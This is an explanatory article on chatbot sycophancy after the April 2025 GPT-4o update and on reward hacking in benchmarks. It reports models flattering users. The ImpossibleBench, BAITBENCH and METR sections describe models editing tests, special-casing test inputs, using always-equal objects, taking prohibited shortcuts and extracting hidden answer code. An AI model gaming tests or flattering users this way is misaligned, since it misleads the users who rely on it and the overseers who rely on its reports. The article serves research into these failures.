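A developer who watched only the approval column would see steady progress. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Unlike in underspecification, the worse model here scores higher on the training goal.

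The example holds only if people reward flattery. Fortune (2026) quotes earlier research by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, that concluded chatbots are sycophantic probably in part because people prefer sycophantic answers. The newsletter Interconnects suggests that sycophancy is most likely when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as ChatGPT's users do.

But ratings cannot be the whole explanation. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

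*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) found that every base model deferred to a claim in the question. Until later training, however, models rarely gave up a stated answer when the user objected. Yang and colleagues' results conflict with this second finding, because base models in their test abandoned correct answers 59 to 78 percent of the time.

These studies are good evidence against blaming ratings for sycophancy in general, but weaker evidence about the cause of the sudden increase in April 2025. OpenAI describes its updates as new rounds of training applied after the base model is trained, so the increase probably came from those later stages. Yang and colleagues examined preference training on prepared pairs of better and worse answers, which may have a different effect from training on thumbs-up ratings by people who have just asked for advice.

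### Why OpenAI did not expect it

OpenAI could have foreseen the flaw in its training goal. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Checking a sample of the answers that earned a thumbs-up for sycophancy might have shown what the new signal would reward.

Testing was a separate failure, since a good test can catch the results of a bad goal. The automated tests did not measure sycophancy. The A/B test used real conversations, but it measured whether people liked the model, which was close to what the new signal had trained it to do. Its good result was therefore weak evidence, like the agreement between Ariane 5's two identical units. The expert testers gave a more independent opinion because they judged the answers against the company's standards of behaviour.

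Some of the harm also depended on conditions that no small trial could reproduce. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. If one in 10,000 had a dangerous conversation in a given week, that would be 50,000 people. A trial with 5,000 users would have only a 39 percent chance of including even one of them, and someone would still have to notice the dangerous conversation.

Long conversations are another such condition. A thumbs-up rates only one reply. OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Dana Calacci, a researcher quoted in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, has found that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people talk to a model. In *FIGS* (2026), Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues simulated conversations with five chatbot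 replies each, and 94 percent of the failures they recorded came after the first reply.

Scale and length help explain why OpenAI missed the rarer and more serious cases, but not why it missed the flattery, which testers sensed before the launch and users complained about within days. Some of the serious cases seem to have begun before the update. According to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Restoring the March version could not solve that problem, and The Decoder notes that this version also had problems with sycophancy.

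### Passing the test without doing the task

Although a programming test gives a more definite result than user approval, it can also fail to measure what its writers want, and language models often exploit the difference. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this by giving models programming tasks with deliberately faulty tests. For example, if the written task implied that a function should return 4 for a certain input, the altered test might require 5. The researchers told the models to follow the written task and not to change the tests, so any model that passed had broken the instructions.

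GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the tasks in one set based on real software projects, and 54 percent in another where the tests contradicted each other. On simpler, self-contained problems with a single altered test, it passed only 2.9 percent. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the answer needed to pass, or created an object that counted as equal to anything it was compared with.

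On the simpler problems, when the tests contradicted each other, strict instructions to stop and report a faulty test cut GPT-5's rate from 92 percent to 1 percent. On the software projects, a similar change cut it only from 66 to 54 percent. Letting the models end the task by asking for a person's help lowered GPT-5's rate on those projects from 54 to 9 percent, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

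Newer models have the same weakness. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents on making predictions from tables of data, with a shortcut planted in each task, such as test cases that nearly duplicated the training examples. The shortcut raised the visible score but was useless on a hidden test. The agents took it in 57 percent of runs. In half the runs, the instructions asked only for a high score, so taking the shortcut was arguably following them. In the other half, a rule prohibited such shortcuts, but agents still used them 54 percent of the time.

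Reinforcement learning may encourage this behaviour. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two models that shared a base model. The one later trained mainly with reinforcement learning exploited weaknesses in the test setup in 13.9 percent of runs, compared with 0.6 percent for the other. Their later training differed in other ways too, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. Removing opportunities to exploit the setup, for instance by hiding files that contained the answers, cut exploits across the benchmark by 88 percent without making the models worse at the tasks.

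Cheating on this scale can make a measurement almost meaningless. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, tried to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

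| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not regard any of these figures as robust. Failing a model for cheating doesn't establish whether it could have done the task honestly. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so easy to see, but warned that future models that appear to cheat less may only have become better at avoiding detection.

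Developers can also be wrong about the environment a test runs in. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that test environments they had assumed to be closed were not.

### New tests, slower releases and written rules

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat personality and reliability problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates before release and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction in training. Volunteers may notice odd behaviour sooner, but people who choose to test a chatbot may differ from those most at risk from it.

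OpenAI also said it would check more thoroughly whether its models follow the Model Spec. The spec already had a rule against sycophancy before April, which gave testers a standard to compare the model's answers with. But the release tests did not check for sycophancy, so the rule could not stop the launch.

OpenAI soon published results from some of the tests it had promised. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), released that August, reported a preliminary finding from real conversations that sycophancy was less common with the new main model than with the latest GPT-4o, by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying users. In October, OpenAI introduced a test for emotional reliance on the chatbot. After working with more than 170 mental health experts, it also reported a 65 to 80 percent reduction in responses that fell short of its standards for people in distress. These improvements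 are large, but OpenAI measured them using its own definitions, tests and grading.

### Has flattery declined?

Sycophancy was still common in 2026. In an independent study, Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight current models in 390 conversations in which a simulated user pressed for agreement or praise. The failure rate ranged from 26 percent for Grok 4.6 to 64 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 27 percent. The researchers designed these conversations to provoke sycophancy, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower. Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of conversations where people sought personal guidance, according to Anthropic figures that the programmer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026. Among these conversations, the rate was 25 percent for those about relationships and 38 percent for those about spirituality.

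Sycophancy shows little sign of a steady decline across the industry. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend over time. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured three generations of Google's Gemini models, whose average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 to 1.83 and then fell to 1.48.

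Sycophancy rankings also depend on what a test measures. Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested in SycEval, which measures how often a model gives way when a user disputes a fact, but the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT, which measures how far a model protects a user's self-image. A company could therefore improve its chatbot's score on one test without making it less sycophantic in other ways.

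Commercial pressure towards sycophancy may be weaker than the success of HH suggests. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 people make decisions about things like investments and charity, some of them after talking to a chatbot. Participants found the standard chatbot more useful and more enjoyable than a version instructed to be more sycophantic. The standard version was already sycophantic, so people may like a limited amount of flattery. It also raised considerations that participants had neglected, and on average it moved them away from their initial leanings, which most of the experts surveyed had not expected.

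Companies can reduce sycophancy quickly with a simple instruction, but the instruction has side effects. When Pulipaka and colleagues told the models to put accuracy first, GPT-6 Astra's failure rate fell from 27 to 3 percent. But in a separate set of conversations that tested whether a model responded properly to users' feelings, its failure rate rose from 1 to 16 percent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose from 6 to 42 percent. Like the thumbs-up signal, the instruction left out something else that people want from a conversation.

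A longer prompt that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth worked better, cutting GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy failures to 8 percent without making the model colder. It had similar effects on three other models. The researchers wrote the prompt with their own scoring rules in mind, so it might do less well on another test. They also advise developers not to train models on their automated judge's scores, because a model could learn to score well on the judge's interpretation of ten rules without becoming more honest or considerate.
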